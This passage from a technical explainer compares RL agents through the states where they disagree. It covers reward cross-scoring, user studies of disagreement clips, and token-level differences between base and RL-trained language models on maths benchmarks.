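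| Case | Fast car's values (front, behind) | Cautious car's values (front, behind) | Last-state importance | Difference between own outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite tastes | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Front is better for both | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Either will do | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

When the cars have opposite preferences, both outcomes have a total value of 1.1. Last-state importance is therefore zero, and DISAGREEMENTS would rank the disagreement last, even though it fully meets the outcome condition. When both cars consider the front position better, DISAGREEMENTS ranks the disagreement high and the filter removes it. Last-state importance is therefore suited to finding performance gaps, and the outcome condition to finding differences in preference.

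Neither measure distinguishes opposite tastes from a disagreement where either outcome will do. The confidence condition might, but it only covers the disagreement state and has the scale problem described above. A simple remedy is to calculate how much each agent favours its own outcome over the other's:

d_A = V_A(o_A) − V_A(o_B)

d_B = V_B(o_B) − V_B(o_A)

Last-state importance equals |d_A − d_B|, so a program that computes it already has all four values needed to find d_A and d_B. With the fast car as A, the pair (d_A, d_B) is (0.7, 0.7) when the agents have opposite preferences, (0.7, −0.7) when the front is better for both, and (0, 0) when neither agent has a preference. If both numbers are negative, each agent rates the other's outcome above its own, which suggests that both agents have made bad decisions or bad estimates.

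These numbers still depend on the agents' own value estimates, and some agents don't act on theirs. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. Each agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated state values. In levels where the agent could pass through the wall at the far end, its value estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Anyone who inferred its preferences from its value estimates would have expected it to stop.

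### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

Without the value estimates, the agents' behaviour alone cannot show whether they differ in ability or in preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a policy as the result of a *planner* turning a reward function into behaviour. In these terms, preference lies in the reward function and ability in the planner. They prove that any policy is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

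A car that always hangs back may have a competent planner and a reward function that favours distance from other cars. It may instead have a reward function that favours speed and a planner that always picks the worst action, or a planner that ignores rewards and always hangs back. All three produce the same behaviour in every state, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the odd ones, because the odd ones are among the simplest. Given a description of the car's policy, it takes only a little more to define a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, together with a planner that takes the action with the highest reward. A realistic account of a driver's goals and weaknesses takes longer to write down.

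The result concerns people, whose reward functions nobody can look up. The developer of trained agents usually has their reward functions. Using them adds an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, but it is a natural one.

### Scoring both agents on both rewards

The simplest way to use the training rewards is to run both agents and score each on both reward functions. If each agent wins on its own, they differ in preference. If one agent wins on both, they differ in ability. Here are invented average returns for the baseline car and a fast car with p = 4:

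| | Reward with p = 0 | Reward with p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious car (trained with p = 0) | 900 | 980 |
| Fast car (trained with p = 4) | 870 | 1,010 |

Each car wins by 30 points on its own reward, so this is a difference in preference. In the next table, the fast car has had too little training:

| | Reward with p = 0 | Reward with p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious car (trained with p = 0) | 900 | 980 |
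| Undertrained fast car (trained with p = 4) | −400 | −360 |

The cautious car scores higher than the undertrained car on both reward functions, including the one it never trained on, so anyone judging by either function would choose the cautious car. The lane-merging experiment left out pairs like this.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, use a larger version of this table. Their system generates many reward functions, trains a policy on each, and scores every policy on every reward. A policy survives only if it gets the highest score on its own reward and also beats random actions on it. They note that a policy can lose on its own reward because training time is limited and another policy's behaviour may happen to transfer well. In a card game, one policy trained to arrange cards according to rules about products and evenly spaced numbers eliminated four other policies by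 outscoring them on their own rewards. One of the four had been trained simply to put cards in ascending order.

Each agent can also win on the other's reward:

| | Reward with p = 0 | Reward with p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious car (trained with p = 0) | 900 | 1,020 |
| Fast car (trained with p = 4) | 930 | 1,000 |

Each car does the other's task better than the car trained for it. It is worth checking whether the two files were swapped before attributing this to the training.

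A tie on one reward gives another mixed case:

| | Reward with p = 0 | Reward with p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious car (trained with p = 0) | 900 | 980 |
| Fast car (trained with p = 4) | 900 | 1,040 |

Here the fast car *Pareto-dominates* the cautious one. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) defines this as scoring at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The fast car is the better choice for anyone who cares only about these two rewards. But it would be harsh to call the cautious car less able, because it does as well as the fast car on the only reward it trained on.

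The last mixed case looks like a plain difference in preference:

| | Reward with p = 0 | Reward with p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious car (trained with p = 0) | 900 | 980 |
| Half-trained fast car (trained with p = 4) | 850 | 986 |

Each car scores higher than the other on its own reward, but the fully trained fast car scored 1,010 on the second reward. The half-trained car is 24 points short of what its reward function allows, which the table shows only if it includes a well-trained reference agent for each reward. The 6-point margin could also be noise. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 200, the difference between two averages over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 9 points.

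Reference agents also help set the scale for scores. Bolouri and colleagues rescale the scores on each reward so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With only two agents, this would give one agent a 0 and the other a 1 on every reward, hiding the size of the gap between them. A better scale for two agents sets a random policy's score to 0 and the reference agent's score to 1.

### The verdict depends on the rewards

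The two cars in the first table can receive a different verdict without any change in how they drive. Their reward functions differ only in the weight on progress, so without discounting each car's return is a straight line in p:

Cautious car: 900 + 20p

Fast car: 870 + 35p

The lines cross at p = 2, so the cautious car wins at p = 0 and the fast car wins at p = 4. But suppose the fast car had trained with p = 1 and learned to race ahead by chance. With p = 1 it scores 905 and the cautious car scores 920, so the cautious car wins at both p = 0 and p = 1, and the difference is one of ability. The disagreement states and the actions in them are the same in both cases. A buyer whose preferences correspond to p = 3 doesn't need to know what the cars trained on and can choose the fast car, which wins by 15 points at that value.

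The rewards in the table may also omit what the agents differ in. In the CoinRun experiments, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran competently to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Suppose a researcher compares an agent from each kind of training. Both were trained on the same reward, 10 points for a coin, so the table has only one column, and the agent that ignores the coin appears less able. Adding a column for reaching the end of the level could show that this agent is good at that instead. The developer would then know to vary the levels, since more training on the old ones would probably not help.

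Mone and colleagues built an example in which a submarine collects treasure and is scored on two objectives, the value of the treasure and the time it takes. The treasures lie on both sides of the map, so policies with nearly the same scores can head in opposite directions. The direction would matter a great deal if one side were another country's waters, but neither objective accounts for it. To find such differences, Mone and colleagues record 50 runs of each policy, train a network to summarise the behaviour in each run, and flag pairs of policies that score alike but behave differently. A person then decides whether a flagged difference matters, since that depends on preferences that the rewards don't include.

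### Labelling each disagreement

Comparing average returns classifies a pair of agents as a whole, but the same comparison can be made for a single disagreement. The program runs each agent from the disagreement state to the end of the episode and scores both runs on both reward functions. Scoring on the second reward function takes no extra simulation, because the program can reuse the recorded runs.

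Suppose that at one narrow gap, the fast car's run scores 25 points less than the cautious car's under the reward with p = 0, but 15 points more under the reward with p = 4. Each car made the better choice by its own standard, so the disagreement is preference-based. At the next bend, the fast car runs off the road and scores 10 points less under both rewards, so this disagreement between the same two cars is ability-based. Unlike the three conditions, these labels don't require either agent to have realistic value estimates. For example, a frog that walks into traffic scores badly whether or not it detected the car.

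One-step handovers are less suitable for labelling disagreements because they can hide a difference in strategy. If the fast car speeds up for one step and the cautious car then takes over, the cautious car may still brake and merge behind the other vehicle. Both runs then end in nearly the same way, so the disagreement seems not to matter even though the strategies clearly differ. It therefore makes sense to label disagreements by letting each agent follow its own policy, and to use handovers for dividing up the gap.

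## Do people judge agents better when they see the disagreements?

A buyer who sees only the clips gets little help from labels and importance scores. Several groups of researchers have therefore tested whether people judge agents better after watching clips of their disagreements. The clips helped most when people had to say which of two agents performed better. There is weaker evidence that they help people identify what an agent prefers. In one study that used written rules instead of clips, contrasting the agents gave people no advantage.

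### Picking the better Frogger player

Amitai and Amir recruited 74 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and showed them videos of the three Frogger agents in pairs. Over ten games, the expert averaged 110,000 points, the agent with restricted vision 55,000 and the half-trained agent 50,000. Participants first had to pass quizzes on the game and on the kind of video they would see. They could replay the videos as often as they liked before choosing the better player, and they earned $3 plus 10 cents for each correct choice.

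One randomly chosen group saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, with a separate video for each agent. The other group saw two disagreement videos for each pair, and each agent was the Leader in one of them. The disagreement group did better on all three pairs. The effect sizes come from the 2021 version of the paper by Amitai and Amir:

| Pair | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and restricted vision | 0.488 | 0.000016 |
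| Expert and half-trained | 0.486 | 0.000017 |
| Restricted vision and half-trained | 0.244 | 0.018 |

The effect size is a rank-biserial correlation. In its standard form, this is the probability that a random member of the first group does better than a random member of the second, minus the probability of the reverse. If answers are either right or wrong and the groups' success rates are q₁ and q₂, it equals

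q₁(1 − q₂) − q₂(1 − q₁) = q₁ − q₂

The disagreement clips therefore raised the success rate by about 49 percentage points for both pairs that included the expert, and by about 24 points for the third pair. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the HIGHLIGHTS group got at most about 51% right on the expert's pairs, which is about what guessing would give.

Amitai and Amir had checked beforehand that HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people compare Frogger agents with very different skill levels. Here, a single clip seems to have caused much of the poor result. It showed the expert jumping between logs with apparent hesitation, and participants counted this against it. One called the expert "very indecisive" and thought the half-trained agent had a plan.

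Everyone in a group watched the same videos, so the experiment tested many people but only one set of summaries for each method. The p-values are good evidence that other viewers would react to these videos in the same way. They are much weaker evidence about new videos, because a different fifth clip might have led viewers to rate the expert more highly. A stronger test would generate, say, twenty sets of summaries from different simulated games and show each set to a few people.

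The correct answer for the third pair is also less certain than for the others. If single-game scores had a standard deviation of 20,000 points, the difference between two ten-game averages would have a standard error of about 9,000, well above the 5,000 points that separated the two weaker agents.

### Naming what highway drivers care about

In the second experiment, forty-five people watched pairs of agents drive on a highway and said which agent showed more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance. Neither agent in a pair was better or worse than the other. Amitai and Amir determined the correct answers from the agents' reward functions. Each participant saw both kinds of summary, in random order, and answered two questions about each pair.

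Amitai and Amir paired the fast-right agent, which was rewarded for speed and for driving in the rightmost lane, with the agent rewarded for keeping away from nearby vehicles. They also paired the fast-right agent with one rewarded for speed and for a clear road ahead. They left out the third possible pair because both of its agents were rewarded for distance from other vehicles.

The disagreement clips had a significant advantage only for the first pair (p = 0.014), mostly because every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it in the rightmost lane. For the second pair, some disagreement clips happened to show the clear-road agent with no vehicles in its lane, so it drove faster than the fast-right agent and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance. On the question about distance, the disagreement clips did worse than HIGHLIGHTS, though the difference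 was not significant (p = 0.187).

The ranking may also help explain the weak result, because last-state importance can leave out the clips that would show how the agents' preferences differ.

### One screen or better clips?

The two methods differed in more than the choice of states. Disagreement clips show both agents on one screen, starting from the same position, whereas HIGHLIGHTS viewers had to remember one video while watching another. In the Frogger experiment, the disagreement videos also ran more slowly, and each agent appeared in ten clips instead of five. Any of these differences could have helped, so the experiments cannot show how much of the gain came from choosing disagreement states.

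Two extra groups of participants would separate the effect of the video layout from the effect of how the states are selected. One group would watch both agents on a single screen, starting from the states that HIGHLIGHTS picks. The other would watch disagreement states in separate videos. The first group would probably gain little if the agents were similar, since the clips would mostly show them moving together.

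In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, every clip showed a pair of robots, and only the selection of clips varied. The robots had to cross a crowd of ten simulated pedestrians. The robots were copies of one agent from three stages of training, with average rewards of 10.0, 16.5 and 21.5. For one set of clips, a search program steered the crowd to make the robots act differently at each step and finish far apart. For the other set, the crowd moved at random. The search program used no Q-values and worked with continuous actions.

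Forty people judged the clips:

| Task | Searched clips | Random clips |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two robots | 95.0% correct (114 of 120) | 54.2% correct (65 of 120) |
| Rank all three robots | 65% correct (26 of 40) | 30% correct (12 of 40) |

Guessing would give 50% on the first task and about 17% on the second. So how the clips are selected can make a large difference by itself when both robots are in the same clip.

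The choice of clips mattered most for the two better robots. With random clips, only 35% of participants agreed that it was easy to distinguish the robots they had ranked first and second, compared with about 80% with searched clips. For the robots they had ranked second and third, random clips did at least as well: 80% agreed, compared with about 70% with searched clips. This fits the earlier argument that a random clip will often show no difference between competent agents, because they behave alike in so many situations.

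The searched clips can show situations that the robots would seldom meet, because a program steers the crowd. A viewer then learns which robot copes better with an awkward crowd, but not how often such crowds occur.

### Judging an update

An agent's developers or users face a similar comparison whenever the agent changes, because they must decide whether to keep the old version. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this decision with 280 people and an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid. The agent gains 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It loses 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every step. The participants knew these values.

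In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play one board and corrected the moves they disagreed with. The program had six trained agents with different reward functions. It compared those close to the current agent and offered an update to the one whose choices best matched the participant's corrections so far. The new agent could be worse than the old one, and the instructions warned participants of that.

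Three groups then watched the old and new agents side by side before accepting or rejecting the update. They differed only in the board they saw:

- the board on which they had just given feedback
- a board drawn at random from a pool of 18
- the board on which the two agents' scores differed most

A fourth group saw no demonstration and received every update automatically.

Because all three demonstrations had the same layout, differences between the groups that saw them come from the choice of board. The group that saw the board with the largest score difference was the most accurate at judging whether an update improved the agent's average over the 18 boards, ahead of the groups that saw the feedback board (p = 0.003) and a random board (p < 0.0001). The feedback board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board.

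| Judgement | Feedback board | Largest score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, judged on the feedback board | 89.8% correct | 77.7% correct |
| Harmful updates, judged on all 18 boards | 42.0% correct | 72.7% correct |

People who saw only the feedback board accepted 58% of the harmful updates, against 27% in the other group. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to people habitually assuming that feedback helps. That assumption is often right, since 65% of the automatic updates in the fourth group raised the average score. The way the program chose updates may also have contributed. It looked for an agent that agreed with the participant's corrections, so even a harmful update had a good chance of looking sensible on the board where the participant had just made some of those corrections.

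Better judgements led to better agents. After five rounds, the agents of participants who had seen the largest score differences averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for automatic updates. Participants then chose whether they or their agent would play a final round for a bonus. Those who let their agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves, but only in the group that had seen the largest score differences.

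The p-values for the overall comparisons are probably too small. Solomon and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic U cannot exceed the product of the two group sizes. With 73 and 62 people, the limit is 4,526, but the reported U is 24,771. They must therefore have counted each person's judgements separately, although five judgements from one person are weaker evidence than one each from five people. The 31-point difference on harmful updates is large enough that it would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

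A more important limit is that Solomon and colleagues selected boards by score under a known evaluation reward, not by whether the agents' actions differed. If two agents reached the same score by different routes, that board would not stand out, even if the user cared about the route. The same reward also defined the right answers, which gave this selection a built-in advantage. A program that can score both agents on all 18 boards could simply report which is better. The demonstration is more useful when the known reward captures only part of what the user wants.

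Even with a perfect reward, one extreme board can mislead people. Suppose the new agent wins by 10 points on one board and loses by 1 point on each of the other 17. On average, it does about 0.4 points worse per board, but the demonstration shows its one big win.

### When a contrast gets in the way

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, found no advantage for contrastive explanations. Their participants predicted an agent's next move in a 20-by-20 maze using a decision tree, a flow chart of true-or-false questions about the agent's position.

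A complete tree gives a move at the end of every branch. A contrastive tree gives a move only in the disagreement states, where the agent acts differently from a player called Alice, and otherwise indicates that the agent does the same as Alice. Participants had to memorise Alice's rule: move up if the vertical position is below 10, otherwise move down, and stay put if the way is blocked.

Small trees had four or five endings and large ones nine or ten. The results for the 51 people who passed the practice questions were:

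| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but participants found the complete tree significantly easier whenever it was small. The contrastive tree never had a significant advantage, even when it was about half as large as the complete tree.

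The tasks explain much of the apparent conflict with the Frogger result. Suppose the agent's vertical position is 6 and the contrastive tree indicates that it does the same as Alice. The participant has to recall Alice's rule, notice that 6 is below 10, and check that the square above is free before answering "up". The complete tree gives "up" directly. The question concerns only one agent, so referring to a second policy just adds work.

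To choose between two Frogger players, a person needs to know about both. A disagreement clip shows them together, whereas separate videos make the viewer compare them from memory. In both experiments, people did better with the format that left them less to work out.

The studies also compared contrast with different alternatives. The complete trees matched the agent's policy in at least 99% of the tested states, which no set of five clips could do. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that contrast might work better than much larger complete trees, but they kept theirs small enough to fit on a screen. Their agents followed randomly generated rules with at most four conditions. A tree for a whole Frogger policy would probably be far too large to read, so a list of differences may be the only description short enough to use.

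An explanation that helps people with one task also may not help them with another. Participants in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) saw altered game images that showed how a situation would have to change for the agent to act differently. The images helped them understand the agents' strategies but did not help them choose the right agent for a particular job. A study of whether disagreement clips help buyers should therefore ask participants to choose an agent as a buyer would.

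### Adding the reasons

A clip shows what an agent did but not which reward it was trained to maximize. If a car moves into the rightmost lane, the agent may be rewarded for being in that lane or for any lane change.

*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) combines clips with reward decomposition, shown as a bar chart of how much of each kind of reward the agent expects. The clips, called contrastive highlights, adapt DISAGREEMENTS to a single agent and show the results of its chosen action and its second choice on one screen.

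Combining clips with charts helped people identify the agents' preferences significantly better than either alone in two studies, one with 90 people and one with 50. The full paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), gives the success rates and adds a control group that saw an ordinary summary. Without that group it has 88 and 49 participants, so it probably describes the same two studies rather than a replication.

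The three agents drove on the simulated highway and differed in how many points they earned for changing lanes, for speed and for being in the rightmost lane. One agent, for instance, earned 8 points for being in the rightmost lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speed. Participants saw four situations for each agent and judged which of two rewards it prioritized.

| Explanation | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
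|---|---|---|
| Clips and charts | 64% | 63% |
| Charts only | 45% | 48% |
| Clips only | 42% | 40% |
| Ordinary summary | 31% | Not tested |

According to the shorter paper, participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent. Guessing among three answers would be right about 33% of the time, so the ordinary summary did not help and clips alone helped only a little. The combination helped most with an agent whose preference for changing lanes was easy to confuse with its preference for the rightmost lane, which is where one would expect the charts to be most useful.

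The choice of states mattered here too. Amitai and colleagues first tried states with large differences between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. But after taking their second choice once, the agents had a strong incentive to return to their original path, so the two runs looked almost identical. The researchers then ranked states by the value of the final outcomes instead. This problem affects comparisons of two agents less, because each agent keeps following its own policy after the split.

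A researcher could also show these charts for a state where two agents disagree, with one set of bars for each agent, but these studies tested only one agent at a time. The charts require a network that learns a separate Q-value for each kind of reward, so drawing them for an ordinary trained agent would take further work.

### Confidence and satisfaction

People's own ratings were a poor guide to which explanations worked. In both experiments that compared disagreement clips with HIGHLIGHTS, confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two methods (p = 0.17 for satisfaction in the Frogger experiment). Most participants in the highway experiment considered the methods equally beneficial. Of the rest, more found the disagreement clips helpful than the HIGHLIGHTS clips, but more found the HIGHLIGHTS clips pleasing to watch.

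Solomon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall satisfaction either, with averages between 4.61 and 4.98 out of 7. On one item, participants who watched the feedback board rated the demonstration as more helpful for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent than those who watched the largest score difference did. However, the feedback-board participants also accepted about twice as large a share of the harmful updates.

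In the study by Amitai and colleagues, participants who saw the ordinary summary reported the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, but got only 31% of the answers right. The difference in satisfaction was not significant. When participants in the second study ranked the three explanations they had seen, 57% put the clips first and 53% put the combination last, although it had produced the most correct answers. Some found it too much to take in at once, and Amitai and colleagues suggest letting users open one part at a time.

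A developer who chooses a summary format by asking users which they like therefore risks choosing one that doesn't work. It is safer to test the format on pairs of agents whose differences are already known and count users' correct answers. Buyers can't run that test themselves, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have judged correctly. The participants who saw an indecisive frog and rejected the best player couldn't tell that the clip was unrepresentative.

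## What do disagreements reveal about language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, which makes it a policy like the others in this comparison. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) defines the state as the text so far, including the question, and the action as the next token, which is then added to the text. In the paper's task, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

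Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, often on maths problems whose answers a program can check. The base model and the resulting *trained model* are two agents, and a disagreement state is a text after which they choose different next tokens. In 2026, several groups compared such pairs to find out what reinforcement learning changes.

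Text is a convenient world for this. A copy of the text is a complete copy of the state, and the only randomness comes from the models' own sampling. The drawback is that language models produce probabilities, not Q-values, so there is no action gap to show how much a choice matters. Researchers often use *entropy* instead:

H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. It measures how uncertain the model is, not how much the choice of token matters, since a model can be unsure between "maybe" and "perhaps", which mean nearly the same thing.

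Vassoyan and colleagues found a case where the two coincide. They taught an 85-million-parameter model to add numbers of up to a certain length, then used reinforcement learning to train it on slightly longer numbers. The model's mistakes clustered at a few "critical tokens", where it tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. It was unusually uncertain at these tokens, and whenever it got one wrong, the final answer was wrong too.

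### How many next-token choices change

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, a March study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. They compared it with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One method, SimpleRL, kept the model close to the base, while the other, DAPO, allowed larger changes. The trained models acted as Leaders and wrote answers to problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At each token, the researchers compared the two models' probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

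JS(p, q) = ½D(p ‖ m) + ½D(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. JS is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2, or about 0.69.

The divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. A model trained to imitate worked answers differed from the base model at many more positions, so further training doesn't always change a model at so few positions.

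Meng and colleagues calculated these percentages using only the most likely tokens that together reached 70% probability, the same cutoff used to generate the text. If one model gives a token 71% probability and the other gives it 99%, both truncated distributions contain only that token, so the divergence is zero. However, the pattern was similar with the full distributions.

Where the divergence was above 0.1, the trained model's top-ranked token was already among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with modest differences for most tokens and large ones for a few.

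Meng and colleagues then had the two models write answers together. The base model wrote most of the text, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They also did the reverse. The table shows accuracy on AIME and the average number of tokens that changed per response:

| Training and test | Base model | Base model with swaps | Trained model | Trained model with swaps |
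|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, 2024 | 8.2% | over 25% (38 tokens) | 25.5% | under 8.3% (29 tokens) |
| SimpleRL, 2025 | 5.3% | over 14% (13 tokens) | 12.7% | under 4% (31 tokens) |
| DAPO, 2024 | 8.2% | over 44% (280 tokens) | 44.8% | under 8.5% (173 tokens) |
| DAPO, 2025 | 5.0% | over 33% (230 tokens) | 32.0% | under 4.5% (181 tokens) |

The swaps replaced 1.5% to 10.1% of the tokens. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of allowed swaps increased, so the gain did not depend on a single token.

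In a further experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, giving extra weight during training to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most raised average accuracy on three tests from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving extra weight to the tokens that were changing least raised it almost as much, to 44.9%, so the experiment doesn't show that training should concentrate on the tokens that change most.

### When exact recovery is guaranteed

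In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested four pairs of models on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most likely next token.

| Base model and training | Different choice, within the base model's top five | Different choice, outside the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% of positions | 0.02% |
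| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% |

The paper's text reports no choices from outside the top five, which contradicts these figures. For the PPO pair, about one in every 830 tokens came from outside the top five.

Akgül and colleagues then let the base model write and replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. The resulting accuracy matched the trained model's exactly for all four pairs. They conclude that a tiny set of token choices accounts for the trained model's entire advantage.

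Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's wherever the two disagree always reproduces the trained model's response word for word. Both models start from the same question. If they agree on the first token, the text already has the trained model's token, and if they disagree, the replacement puts it there. Both models then read the same text, so the same argument applies to every later token. This would be true even if the base model had learned nothing and disagreed at 99% of positions. It is the language-model version of the earlier result that disagreement states account for the whole gap between two deterministic agents.

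A weaker version of the argument applies to the swaps by Meng and colleagues, whose models sampled their tokens. If the trained model supplies every token where the two models' distributions differ much, the combined model must behave rather like the trained model. Meng and colleagues prove that if swaps occur wherever the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds ε, the divergence between the combined model and the trained model over whole responses is at most ε times the average number of unswapped tokens. The recovery and the collapse in the other direction are therefore unsurprising, and the main finding is that so few swaps were needed.

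The study by Akgül and colleagues also uses the rarity of disagreements as its main evidence. They measured the disagreement rates on the base model's own responses, but full replacement follows the trained model's text. They give the same percentages for both, although the rates could differ.

Partial replacement provides better evidence because it isn't guaranteed to work. Akgül and colleagues used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy was above 1.2, without checking whether the models disagreed. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. Accuracy matched the trained model's for the 7B pair trained with GRPO, came close for the PPO pair, and improved substantially for the other two. Disagreements where the base model was confident therefore seem to matter less, at least on these problems.

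The procedure also doesn't guarantee the result of the random control, in which Akgül and colleagues inserted a random alternative from the base model's top 20 tokens at the disagreement positions. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse, so changing the token is not enough by itself to improve accuracy. This test is easy to pass, though, because the trained model's choice ranked about second on average in the base model's list, whereas a token ranked fifteenth may make no sense. Inserting the base model's second choice would be a fairer control.

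Another fair comparison is between rules for choosing which tokens to replace. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adjusts each rule's threshold so that they all replace the same share of tokens. Otherwise a rule could score higher simply by taking more tokens from the trained model.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a more revealing set of controls in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Their main pair of models was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, and a version they trained on maths problems. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If the tokens differed, they added the trained model's token to the text. If the tokens matched, they sampled the next token from the base model's probabilities, which usually produced its first choice.

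About 96% of the text therefore came from the base model's sampling, and the response could depart from what the trained model would have written. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses to each:

| Method | Correct responses | Problems solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
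| Base model, starting with "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

Borrowing the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 77.0% to 108.6%. On MATH-500, it recovered 86.5% to 106.6% of the gain for three pairs, including an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

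Every response with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing only that word recovered 35% of the gain. This estimate is uncertain because the base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across runs. Adding "I", which makes the opening even more like the trained model's, reduced the recovery to about 17%.

The row with the base model's own top token is a stricter control than random substitution. At a disagreement, the borrowing rule supplies the trained model's token, which also stops the base model from sampling an unlikely token by chance. Using the base model's top token prevents those unlikely samples too, but without any input from the trained model. Accuracy was then 3.7 points lower than with the trained model's tokens, so most of the benefit after the opening came from the particular tokens the trained model supplied.

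Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the token replacements changed ordinary words, while opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up about 2%. One such pause made a difference on a problem about pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The solution so far had 51 pairs in one family and 67 in another, for a total of 118. The base model's next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's token was "Wait", and a check for overlap between the families followed. One pair belonged to both, so the answer was 117.

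When a fixed rule inserted "Wait" after certain formulas, the base model's accuracy fell to 4.48%, so pausing more often was not enough to improve it. Even a well-placed "Wait" did not always lead to a correct answer. In a geometry problem, it introduced a correct doubt about an assumption, but the response still relied on the assumption and got the wrong answer.

### Why a few tokens can change a whole response

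These responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so even the four per cent taken from the trained model came to about 250 tokens per response. Each of those tokens became part of the state from which the base model continued. The responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own, which averaged 3,248 tokens, and almost as long as the trained model's, which averaged 6,504.

Changes in probability at a few tokens can also compound into a large difference in success. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens depends on 20 choices. At each one, the base model ranks the right token second, with a probability of 40%, while the trained model gives it 95%. The models disagree at only 2% of positions, and the trained model's preferred token is always among the base model's top two. But the trained model gets all 20 choices right about 36% of the time, while the base model does so about once in 91 million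 attempts.

For the same reason, the trained model's responses could differ greatly from the base model's even though nearly all the new choices come from the base model's top five tokens. Choosing among five tokens at each step allows about 10⁶⁹⁹ different responses of 1,000 tokens. Most would be nonsense, but some could contain arguments that the base model would practically never write.

Two models can differ greatly in ability even when they rarely disagree. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and a reasoning model with 8 billion. The models disagreed markedly on about 8% of tokens, mostly early in the response and often where it set out a plan. When the larger model wrote those tokens, the smaller one achieved most of the larger one's performance on maths problems. The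 models differ in size as well as training, so this result is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

### New ability or better selection?

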